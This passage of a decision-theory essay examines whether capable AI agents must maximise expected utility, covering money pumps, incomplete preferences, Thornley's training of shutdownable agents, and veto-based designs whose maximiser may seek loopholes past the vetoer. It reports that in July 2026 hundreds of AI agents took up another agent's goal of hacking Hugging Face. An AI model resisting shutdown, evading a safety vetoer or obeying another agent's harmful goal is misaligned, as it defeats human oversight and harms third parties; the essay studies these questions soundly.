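Ronnie would refuse to pull the trigger if he knew whether chamber 1 was loaded. If it was, pulling would certainly kill Amber, and if it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her. But because he doesn't know, he rounds the risk to zero, and the chance of saving many people means that he should pull. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom, so no utility function over these outcomes fits them.

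An agent that rounds a 1% risk of killing someone down to zero would treat a hundred separate acts with that risk as safe, though together they have about a 63% chance of causing at least one death. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance of risk, which would require it to keep track of its past.

He also describes two ways to train such an agent, though he reports no experiments. One is to punish it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result is good. For example, the agent would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovered. The other is to let one module maximise reward while a second vetoes its dangerous proposals. Barrington argues that neither agent would face pressure to become an expected-value maximiser, because breaking a duty would never earn more reward.

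This seems right about training, but it partly depends on how one describes the outcome. The first agent still learns to maximise an expected reward, and its choices could fit a utility function that accounts for the risk of each act. In the second design, the maximiser has a reason to find harmful acts that the vetoer fails to recognise. Barrington accepts that his agents would look for loopholes, so their designers would have to specify the duties very precisely.

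### Agents that leave options unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving up completeness instead, in order to build capable agents that don't resist shutdown. Such an agent would prefer one future to another only if it ran for the same length of time in both. It would prefer five coins to four in a long run, and three to two in a short run, but it would have no preference between a long run and a short one.

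This lack of preference differs from indifference. An agent that was indifferent between two coins in a short run and five in a long run would prefer the short run if it contained a third coin, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference. No utility function can represent its preferences, because the function would have to give two coins and three coins in a short run the same utility as five in a long run, while also ranking three coins above two.

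Thornley and four colleagues tested a training method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. An agent's reward for each run depended on how its result compared with the best possible for a run of that length. The reward shrank if the agent had already chosen that length earlier in the series of runs.

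A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose the agent does four runs and collects every coin it can in each, but a run's reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of the same length. If the agent always chooses the long run, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44. If it picks long or short at random with equal odds each time, it earns about 3.71 on average. It can't alternate between them, because it doesn't remember earlier runs.

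The trained agents chose between the lengths fairly evenly and still collected coins effectively, while agents trained with an ordinary reward nearly always chose one length. Thornley and colleagues later extended the method to larger neural networks and a language model. These are early tests, and choosing at random in a grid doesn't show that a powerful agent would accept shutdown when it had much more at stake. Researchers also dispute whether a trader could exploit agents with incomplete preferences.

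The work does show that a system can be designed to fit the claim about training but not the claim about behaviour. Reinforcement learning produced the pattern of choice that Thornley wanted, and no utility function over single runs represents the preferences he describes. The agent can still be described as maximising expected reward over a whole series of runs, but that description does little to help predict whether it will press the button next time.

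### Roles and norms instead of one utility function

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that an AI system should have a single utility function that captures everything people want. They think that some human values cannot be measured on a common scale, and that people construct many of their preferences from reasons as they go along. They argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

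One of their proposals concerns how AI systems should model the people they serve. Researchers often assume that people choose an option c with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect maximisation. This treats mistakes as random, but people make systematic ones, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource-rational models, which describe people as doing as well as they can with limited time, memory and attention. This is closer to expected utility than it may seem, since one can often describe a resource-rational agent as maximising utility minus a penalty for the resources used in thinking, much as Omohundro did.

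Their proposals for AI systems are more radical. A system with a narrow job could have preferences that are consistent within the job but don't extend beyond it. A translation program, for instance, could rank translations without any preference between translating and being switched off. A general assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, and other systems should follow the norms of their own roles. The people affected would negotiate these norms, so different systems would have different ones.

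Norms often rule acts out entirely instead of just counting against them, so one could represent them as constraints like Barrington's or as a utility function with very large penalties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a research agenda, not a finished design, and describe their arguments as relatively brief. They make a good case that people might want systems of this kind, but experiments are needed to determine whether such systems would be as capable as their rivals.

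### Do tools turn into agents?

The best-known argument against limited designs is commercial. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded Open Philanthropy, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose to agents.

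First, having people approve each step is slow and expensive. If a job has 500 steps and each approval takes a minute, the approvals alone take more than eight hours. A competitor that lets its system act without approval will finish sooner and pay less. Second, Gwern argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. Even a system that only answers questions would therefore give better answers if it were an agent internally.

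The first part has held up very well. Levine describes how early chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, whereas their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. He measures progress by how long a human would need to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time. This rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. Drexler had argued that general agents offered no compelling value beyond what services could, but customers seem to disagree.

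But the agents on sale in 2026 still share some features with tools. Many of them take a task from a user, work on it with the permissions the user has granted, and stop when they have finished. They have much more freedom than Google Maps, but their goals are often as bounded as Drexler wanted. These limits can fail when agents give each other work. Levine reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a person, gave it to them.

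Gwern's argument also doesn't show that commercial agents must maximise expected utility. Customers pay for finished work, and an agent can finish work without ranking every possible future. Agents with absolute constraints or incomplete preferences can also act on their own, so the argument counts against them only if their restrictions make them less useful. A vetoer that kept blocking harmless jobs would face the same commercial pressure as a person who must approve every step.

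## Whether avoiding sure losses requires expected utility

Bales's exploitability premise covers all four axioms, so it is false if an agent can violate even one of them without accepting a sure loss. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough attempt to build the money pumps that the premise needs. He found what he considers compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. He wanted to show that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. People forecasting AI behaviour have a slightly different question, which is whether a capable agent could violate an axiom and still avoid sure losses, even if a philosopher would call it irrational.

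### When the agent can see the trades coming

An agent loses money on the circular trades in apples, bananas and carrots only if it considers each offer on its own. If it knows about all three offers, it can work out that it would accept the last one and end up with an apple and less money. It prefers the banana it gets from the first trade, so it stops after that trade.

Gustafsson's pump also works on agents that look ahead. The agent has the same circular preferences and again starts with an apple. The trader makes these offers in turn and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one:

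1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a carrot.
3. Swap the apple for a banana.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would take the banana, which it prefers to an apple. It prefers a carrot to a banana, so it would accept the second offer instead of waiting for the third. It prefers an apple to a carrot even if the apple costs a penny, so it pays the penny at the first offer. It could have kept the apple without paying by refusing all three offers. The argument doesn't require the agent to rank every pair of options. With slightly stronger assumptions, it also covers circles in which the agent is indifferent at some steps.

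### Options the agent doesn't rank

Completeness is the most disputed of the axioms. Suppose an agent owns a violin and has no preference between it and a certain painting, even when the violin comes with £10 less. Like the coin-collecting agents that Thornley proposed, this agent has what philosophers call a preferential gap rather than indifference, and completeness forbids such gaps. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out exactly when small changes like the £10 reveal a gap, and concluded that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

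The agent prefers the violin (A) to the violin with £10 less (A−), but doesn't rank either against the painting (B). A trader offers the painting in exchange for the violin, and the agent has no objection, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the violin in exchange for the painting and £10. The agent has no objection to that either. If it makes both trades, it has its violin back but has lost £10.

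However, the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. It may stop after the first and keep the painting, so Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. Thornley proposed a rule that removes the danger: the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took the painting, and A− is worse than A, so it refuses the second trade. Refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, because it has no preference between A− and B.

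The rule never makes an agent that looks ahead choose something it likes less than another available option. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent likes Z even less than Y. Then Z is also worse than X, so turning down X could only have led to something worse, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X. The proof assumes foresight and transitive strict preferences, but not completeness.

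### What the theorems prove

In 2023 Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. He meant that nobody has proved that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. He went through the results that people cite:

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms. Losses play no part in them.
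- Dutch book arguments, such as the one about apples and a coin, do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities and not its preferences.
- Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relied most, does concern inferior strategies, but Wald assumed complete and transitive preferences from the start.
- Omohundro tried to derive the theory from vulnerabilities, but left out completeness and continuity.

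Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. The ones about preferences assume completeness, so the number of theorems that support expected utility is no evidence for completeness. But money-pump arguments have premises that could be true even though nobody can prove them.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses. His agents compare whole plans, set aside any plan that is worse than another available plan, and choose freely among the rest. They also never switch to a plan that was worse than something they could have had earlier. No series of trades can force such an agent into a sure loss, and the agent won't drift into one either. This holds whether the agent makes a new plan at each step or reasons backwards from the end. It also holds when chance affects the outcome, but for an agent that replans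 at each step, the proof also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

### A pump for agents with gaps

Gustafsson's own pump for completeness is more elaborate than the two trades above. The agent starts with the violin, and the trader again leaves once it accepts an offer:

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The violin and £10 less |
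| 2 | The violin and £20 less |
| 3 | The painting |
| 4 | The painting and £10 less |

At the fourth offer, the agent might keep the violin or pay £10 for the painting, since it doesn't rank these options. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the painting and £10 less, which is worse than getting the painting for nothing, and couldn't lead to an outcome it prefers. So a cautious agent accepts the third offer. This means that at the second offer it is choosing between the violin with £20 less and the painting, and it could choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it £20 poorer instead of £10, and again couldn't lead to an outcome it prefers. So it pays £10 at once, though it could have kept the violin for nothing by refusing all four offers.

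This argument needs ten assumptions. Some are mild, such as the assumption that if £10 off the violin doesn't close the gap, some small sum off the painting won't close it either. The controversial one is decision-tree separability, the assumption that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still get. An agent that follows Thornley's rule also considers what it has turned down. It would refuse the fourth offer because it has already turned down the chance to have the painting for free, so it has no reason to pay at the first offer to avoid the fourth.

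Gustafsson replies that by the fourth offer the free painting is gone, so the agent should ignore it like any other sunk cost. The agent may keep to its original plan, but paying £10 for the painting wouldn't be irrational, so he thinks rationality can't require the rule.

That may be correct, but a forecaster only needs to know whether agents can follow the rule, and they can do so without acting against a preference. Gustafsson also applies his precaution to agents that are certain how they will settle later ties. An agent that was sure it would refuse the fourth offer would still have to pay £10 to avoid reaching it. A capable agent seems very unlikely to do this, so the money pump for completeness is probably the weakest of his three.

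### A contract to complete one's preferences

A different argument is that agents with gaps would do better by closing them. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine sharing a pizza. Each of them can veto any swap he dislikes, so together they act like one agent with incomplete preferences. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | David | John |
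|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that over many evenings they refuse the first kind of swap 30 times and the second kind 20 times. They could instead sign a contract in which David always allows his swap and John allows his with a probability of two-thirds. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but 20 pepperoni pizzas replace 20 mushroom ones. David gains 40 units of utility from John's concession and loses 20 from his own, and John likewise gains 40 and loses 20. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with gaps of this kind has a similar reason to complete its preferences, which would make it a utility maximiser,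 although Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.

In the comments, Thornley replied that the gain comes from the vetoes, not from completeness. John and David consider each swap on its own. An agent that considered whole sequences of swaps would trade mushroom for anchovy whenever it knew it could then get pepperoni, and it would still not rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni.

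Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades are coming. Someone offered an anchovy pizza can't be sure that an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley extended his rule to cover this uncertainty. If there is an even chance of a later pepperoni offer, taking the anchovy is a lottery, which the agent can compare with keeping the mushroom pizza. If the agent has no idea that further offers are possible, it may miss out, but it won't know that it has and so won't be motivated to change its preferences.

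Wentworth and Lorell accept that their argument doesn't yet cover partners with different beliefs about future offers, or agents that value a pizza differently as time runs out. Thornley accepts that training, or a designer who looks further ahead than the agent does, might complete the agent's preferences. He also accepts that an agent with incomplete preferences may be indifferent to having them completed, and in 2023 he was still looking for a way to prevent this.

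### When chance decides which choice comes up

Uncertainty also creates a difficulty for the simplest form of Thornley's rule. Suppose a coin toss determines which choice the violin's owner will face. On heads, it can have the violin, or the painting and £10 less. On tails, it can have the painting, or the violin and £10 less. It has four plans:

| On heads | On tails | A ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
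| Violin | Violin, £10 less | The violin is better by more than £10 |
| Painting, £10 less | Painting | The painting is better by more than £10 |
| Violin | Painting | They are within £10 of each other |
| Painting, £10 less | Violin, £10 less | None |

The last plan gives the agent an even chance of each object and always costs £10. The plan above it gives the same chance for nothing. An agent that only avoids options worse than those it has turned down could still follow the last plan, because if the coin lands heads, nobody has offered it the painting for nothing. An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen's agents do, will rule out the last plan.

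But each of the three remaining plans fits some complete ranking, and this holds much more generally. Suppose an agent's preferences are those on which several utility functions agree. In any finite problem, if the agent prefers no other plan or random mixture of plans to a given plan, that plan maximises some weighted average of the utility functions. The agent avoids sure losses without having a complete ranking, but once it has picked a plan, an observer can describe its choices as if it had one.

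Wentworth made much the same objection in the comments on Petersen's article. He argued that Petersen's agent completes its preferences all at once, when it picks its plan. Someone who wants an AI to leave its off-switch alone cares about what it will do, and gains little from knowing that it would have been equally willing to do something else. Petersen replied that choosing a plan doesn't create a preference for it. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water will still walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it may go the other way the next day.

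He did find that such agents can lose some freedom when they come across options they had never considered. If the agent swaps its violin for the painting and then unexpectedly gets a chance to buy the violin back for £10 more than it gave up, it will always refuse, as if it preferred the painting. But he also proved that this loss has a limit. If the options fall into groups, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but none from different groups, its choice always stays open between at least as many options as there are groups.

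The premise that an agent with incomplete preferences must be exploitable is probably false, because such an agent can avoid sure losses without ever choosing against a preference. But Wentworth is right that this may make little visible difference over a single long plan.

### Caution about risk

Most people violate independence in the Allais choices. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a theory on which such choices can be rational, because an agent may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best. The risk-weighted value of the gamble is

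REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

The sum starts with the second-worst outcome, and pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or better. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(pᵢ). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious agent, r(p) is less than p whenever the improvement is uncertain.

For example, let r(p) be p/(2 − p), and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 0.85 and 1. The Allais options then have these values:

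| | Option A: $1 million | Option B: $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| First choice (100% or 90%) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Second choice (50% or 45%) | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The agent therefore makes the same two choices as most people.

In Yudkowsky's money pump, the agent pays a penny before the coin toss and another after it. Gustafsson's version works on an agent that looks ahead. The switch is already at B, where the agent wants it before the toss. But the agent knows that if the coin lands tails, it will want to move the switch to A. So it pays a penny to lock the switch at B, though it could have left it there for nothing.

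This pump doesn't assume completeness, but it rules out only outright reversals of this kind. To establish the full axiom, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness, transitivity and a principle about gambles in which one prize is made worse.

A related money pump targets the preferences in Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. These people are avoiding unknown odds, and Gustafsson's pump is a series of trades in which doing so loses them money.

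### Keeping to a plan

An agent can avoid all of these pumps through resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when it would otherwise choose differently. The cautious agent would leave the switch at B even after tails, and the agent with circular preferences would refuse every offer for its apple.

Gustafsson finds a problem with each way this could work. If the agent keeps to the plan while preferring to abandon it, it acts against everything it cares about at that moment. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes the pump by giving up the preferences he was criticising. If adopting the plan makes it unable to do anything else, it has an option that the original problem didn't include, and one can make that option unattractive by adding a penalty to it. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepted that nobody can exploit a resolute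 chooser. But he argued that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately and not to a whole course of action.

These objections carry less weight in a forecast. Engineers can easily write a program that works out a plan at the start and then carries it out, whether or not each step counts as rational. Before the coin toss, the agent also prefers leaving the switch at B for free to paying a penny to lock it there. So any pressure to stop wasting money could make the agent better at keeping to plans instead of changing its attitude to risk. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's book, points out that his chain of arguments relies on decision-tree separability, which "updateless" agents violate. Such agents choose a policy at the outset and don't revise it as they learn more.

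But being resolute requires more of the cautious agent than of the violin's owner. After tails, the cautious agent has to leave the switch at B even though it prefers A, whereas the violin's owner never has to refuse anything it prefers. This makes the cautious agent's plan less stable, because the agent will want to abandon it when the time comes to follow it.

### A penny against a vanishing risk

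In Gustafsson's example of a continuity violation, someone won't accept any risk of sudden death to get a second chocolate bar. This person would pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether the risk was 10% or one in a trillion. But someone who satisfied the continuity axiom and valued their life at £10 million would stop paying once the risk fell below one in a billion.

Bales pointed out that this isn't a money pump. Each penny buys the person a lower risk of the outcome they most want to avoid, so there is no sure loss. He called the pattern quasi-exploitation and rejected the exploitability premise because of it.

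Gustafsson still finds his argument for continuity compelling. A trader can collect a fixed sum from an agent that violates continuity while almost certainly giving nothing in return. He also argues that if one outcome is infinitely better than another, the agent should pay any finite amount for even the smallest increase in the better outcome's probability, which seems fanatical.

Bales doubts that anyone could easily profit from this. Suppose a stranger promises an AI infinite value in return for £100. The AI should consider whether the stranger is lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, so it will probably refuse. The more serious problem may arise without any trader. Almost everything an agent does slightly changes its risk of destruction, so an agent that always put survival first would hardly ever get to act on its other preferences. That could make the agent much less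 useful, but it wouldn't be a sure loss.

### Which axioms survive

The arguments from sure losses therefore support the axioms to very different degrees:

| Requirement | What an agent that violates it may do | How it can avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| No circular preferences | Pay to keep what it already has | Keep to a plan against its preferences |
| No reversals like the Allais choices | Pay to prevent its own change of mind | Keep to a plan against its preferences |
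| Completeness | Pay to avoid its own later choices | Compare whole plans, never acting against a preference |
| Continuity | Pay a fixed price to remove ever smaller risks | There is no sure loss to avoid |

The first two requirements are weaker than the axioms of transitivity and independence, and Gustafsson needs completeness to derive the full axioms from them. In an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete. So a reason to doubt completeness is also a reason to doubt much of the rest of the theory.

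An agent that gives up completeness can still keep much of expected utility theory. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, showed that dropping the axiom from a standard list leaves a set of expected utilities instead of one. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another only when the first scores higher on every expected utility in the set. The violin's owner might treat the violin as worth £1,000 and the painting as worth anything from £800 to £1,200. It then has no preference between them, and adding £10 to either doesn't create one. But it won't give up the violin and £300 for the painting, because together they are worth £1,300 and the painting is worth at most £1,200. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that decision theory should cover such agents, since incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life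 and the orthodox theory offers no guidance to people who have them.

If we drop continuity instead, each outcome can have a list of utilities in order of priority. The mathematician Melvin Hausner developed a theory of this kind in the 1950s. The agent compares options by their expected utility on the first item, say survival, and considers the second, say chocolate, only to break an exact tie. Theorists have also worked out what remains without both axioms. All these theories still forbid circular preferences, but a forecaster using them has to learn more about a particular agent, such as how wide the gaps in its preferences are and which of its aims always come first.

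## How strongly competition and self-improvement push agents towards consistent choice

Even if an agent can violate some of the axioms safely, other inconsistencies can cost it money. Whether general AI systems will avoid these losses, as Bales's second premise requires, depends on the size of the losses and the resources needed to prevent them.

There is a good case that competition and self-improvement push AI systems strongly towards consistent choice. Developers keep and improve the systems that do best, markets favour competent systems over wasteful ones, and AI systems help to build better successors, for instance by generating training data or finding better training methods. The case is most convincing where somebody measures the waste. For example, a company's accounts will show the loss if its purchasing agent keeps buying and reselling the same parts.

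### A force on agents that already have goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes this pressure as a force that can act on an agent without determining where the agent ends up. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave.

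If the assistant simply likes agreeing to offers, it has no reason to change. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant and its makers then both have a reason to reform its preferences, and a less wasteful rival has an advantage over it. Grace expects a reformed agent to want much the same things as before but to pursue them more effectively, because it will no longer undo its own work.

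In the discussion of Grace's essay, she and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that this explains how weak goals might become strong ones. It doesn't show that an intelligent system must have goals. Richard Ngo, another researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have preferences apart from its behaviour. He compared utility to a video-game character's health points, which are useful in some calculations but wouldn't help design an artificial liver. If he is right, it will be hard to measure the push towards consistent choice, or even to tell which systems it acts on.

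AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists roughly what has to be true before an agent will reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent.
- It can change its own preferences.

The third condition may fail for the fruit-trading agent, which wanted every trade in its circle and so might conclude that losing the money was good. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is, and allows that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". People still make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. But she adds that engineers have quickly built computers that can do things evolution took that long to achieve, so the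 human record may be a poor guide to AI.

### What inconsistency costs in practice

Bales points out that some successful organisations are openly exploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as the three raters. A democracy's policies can also cycle as one government replaces another. Companies and countries face intense competition, yet these procedures survive, presumably because the cycles do little harm or the procedures have other benefits. This evidence is only suggestive, because a board rarely votes on the same three options repeatedly and its competitors mostly use the same procedure.

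Economists have put figures on the cost for households. Suppose a shopper buys these baskets in two successive weeks:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 3 coffee, 1 tea | $7 | $5 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 3 tea | $7 | $5 |

Each week the shopper turns down a cheaper basket but buys that same basket in the other week, when it costs more, so no stable utility function over baskets fits both choices. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket for $5 and sell it to the shopper for $7 a week later, making $4 for every $14 the shopper spent.

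Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, looked for inconsistent choices in two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households. They found them in 396 households, but a trader exploiting them could typically have extracted only about 6% of the money spent on food, or $12.80 from an average monthly bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices could account for that amount. The researchers call this trader "a fictional character", and they had no evidence that anyone was exploiting these households.

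Bales notes that an agent can be money-pumped only by someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. Even then, that person may find it easier to cheat the agent in other ways. People usually take advantage of one another through lies, better information, economic power or threats, and an agent that satisfies all four axioms is still vulnerable to all of these. However, AI systems may be easier to pump than people, because someone with access to an agent's code could search it for inconsistencies and exploit them in every copy.

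Competition can even protect inconsistent agents. If one trader charges the fruit-trading agent a penny a swap, a rival can win the agent's business by charging half a penny, and traders can keep undercutting each other until almost no profit is left. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that competitive markets protect consumers with unusual preferences from many forms of exploitation, including some that a monopolist could have used. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading has costs, sure losses are plausible only for agents that mispredict their own future behaviour. Markets don't reliably eliminate agents with inaccurate beliefs either. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that traders who forecast badly are certain to lose their influence only under fairly restrictive conditions, and that otherwise their survival depends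 on their attitude to risk as well as their errors.

The best evidence that inconsistency costs people money comes from Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, and scored how closely each person's choices fitted some utility function. When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, even compared with households of similar income and education. Consistency itself may not cause this large difference, because people who concentrate during an experiment may also be more careful with their money. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that correlations of this kind can change sign when researchers measure inconsistency in dollars instead of percentages,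 although experimental data are less sensitive to this choice.

### What natural selection has produced

Bales cites evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms at least approximately, while people violate them in various ways. If pressure towards competence always increased consistency, one might expect people to be the more consistent ones. One explanation is that simple preferences are easier to keep consistent. An agent that distinguishes three options has three pairs to rank, but one that distinguishes 100 has 4,950. People also respond to things that an animal may ignore, such as whether an offer is fair.

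Experiments on animals have more mixed results. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys trade off the size of a reward against its probability much as the theory requires. But *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) tested the independence axiom in the same kind of way on two monkeys and 126 people. Both monkeys violated it significantly, while the people's choices on average did not. In *Risky choice*, three monkeys seldom reversed a preference outright, but their preferences shifted about as often and as strongly as people's do.

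Very simple animals can be inconsistent too. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that a tiny worm can have circular preferences among three odours. At certain doses, the worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Male fruit flies, by contrast, rank potential mates in a consistent order, and Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* that the males have more offspring as a result. These results don't support a general rule that intelligence makes animals either more or less consistent.

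Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and this can require choices that look inconsistent. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that even circular choices can maximise an animal's fitness, because having a certain option available may insure it against a run of bad luck. The University of Bristol illustrates related work with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. With some invented figures, suppose the developer has six months and can choose from these houses:

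| House | Time needed | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | £20,000 |
| B | 5 months | £35,000 |
| C | 4 months | £30,000 |

If only A and B are for sale, the developer should buy B, since there isn't time for both. If C is also for sale, the developer should buy A and then C, for a profit of £50,000. An observer who recorded only the first purchase would see the developer switch from B to A merely because C was available. "Correcting" this behaviour would reduce the profit.

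Animals can make mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings, as the bird did when it attacked its reflection in Omohundro's car. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that rules that work well where an animal evolved may work very badly in a laboratory. Training may likewise make an AI system consistent in situations like those it trained on but leave it inconsistent elsewhere.

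### The cost of computation

Suppose an agent can take on any combination of 30 projects, and the value of each depends on which others the agent chooses. There are about a billion combinations, so a computer that checks a billion a second would finish in about a second. With 60 projects, it would take more than 36 years.

Better methods than checking everything often exist, but they have limits. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, discuss problems that computer scientists call NP-hard. If a widely accepted conjecture is true, no method can solve every large case of such a problem in a realistic time. Many models of rational choice involve NP-hard problems.

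Any process that maximises expected utility has to get from each situation to the right choice, and this is difficult whether the process is unconscious, a neural network or a quantum computer. The difficulty therefore remains despite the common reply that an agent need only behave as if it maximised expected utility, just as a bird can fly without knowing aerodynamics. Evolution could in principle have supplied the answers in advance, but people meet an unlimited variety of new situations. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that if the work is left to evolution, evolution faces the same problem. The same seems true if the work is left to training.

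These results concern solving every case exactly. A method can be fast and accurate on a restricted set of cases, and van Rooij and colleagues recommend describing minds in terms of the problems they can actually solve. An agent can also be consistent with little computation by ignoring detail. One that always buys the cheapest item never contradicts itself, but it will buy many poor-quality items. Limits on computation therefore restrict how consistent an agent can be while it pursues complicated aims, and the pressure to become more competent may sometimes make it less consistent.

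The exploiter has a similar problem. Echenique and colleagues calculated that 26 shopping records contain about 4 × 10²⁵ potential circles. The exploiter can use a fast procedure to check whether the records are inconsistent, but not to calculate how much money each circle would yield.

### Building a successor

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies. Bales describes a reason why they might not want to. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. If the successor is to have a strict ranking of all three, it must reverse at least one of these preferences:

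| Preference reversed | Successor's ranking | A swap the successor will pay for |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | C for A |
| A over B | B, C, A | A for B |
| B over C | C, A, B | B for C |

Whichever ranking the agent chooses, the successor will sometimes pay to swap an option for one the agent likes less. If both would pay a penny for any swap they want, the first successor will pay a penny to swap C for A. The agent would have paid a penny for the opposite swap, so by the agent's standards the successor has lost at least 2p. The agent itself loses 3p each time a trader takes it round the whole circle. If it expects to meet such a trader ten times, and expects the successor to swap C for A a hundred times, the repair costs at least £2 and prevents a loss of only 30p. A successor that was indifferent between all three options would avoid these payments, but it would also pass up every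 improvement the agent wanted.

This argument assumes that the agent cares about what happens, not just about what it does, and that it judges its successor's swaps one at a time. An agent that cared more about the money might accept any of the three rankings. The argument also doesn't apply to human developers, who needn't share the agent's preferences and can choose whichever ranking suits them. The argument therefore weakens the case that AI systems will make themselves consistent more than the case that people will make them consistent.

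### When consistency is worth paying for

Suppose an AI purchasing agent makes a million trades a year, and each exploited inconsistency costs £5. If q is the chance that somebody exploits any given trade, the expected annual loss is

1,000,000 × q × £5

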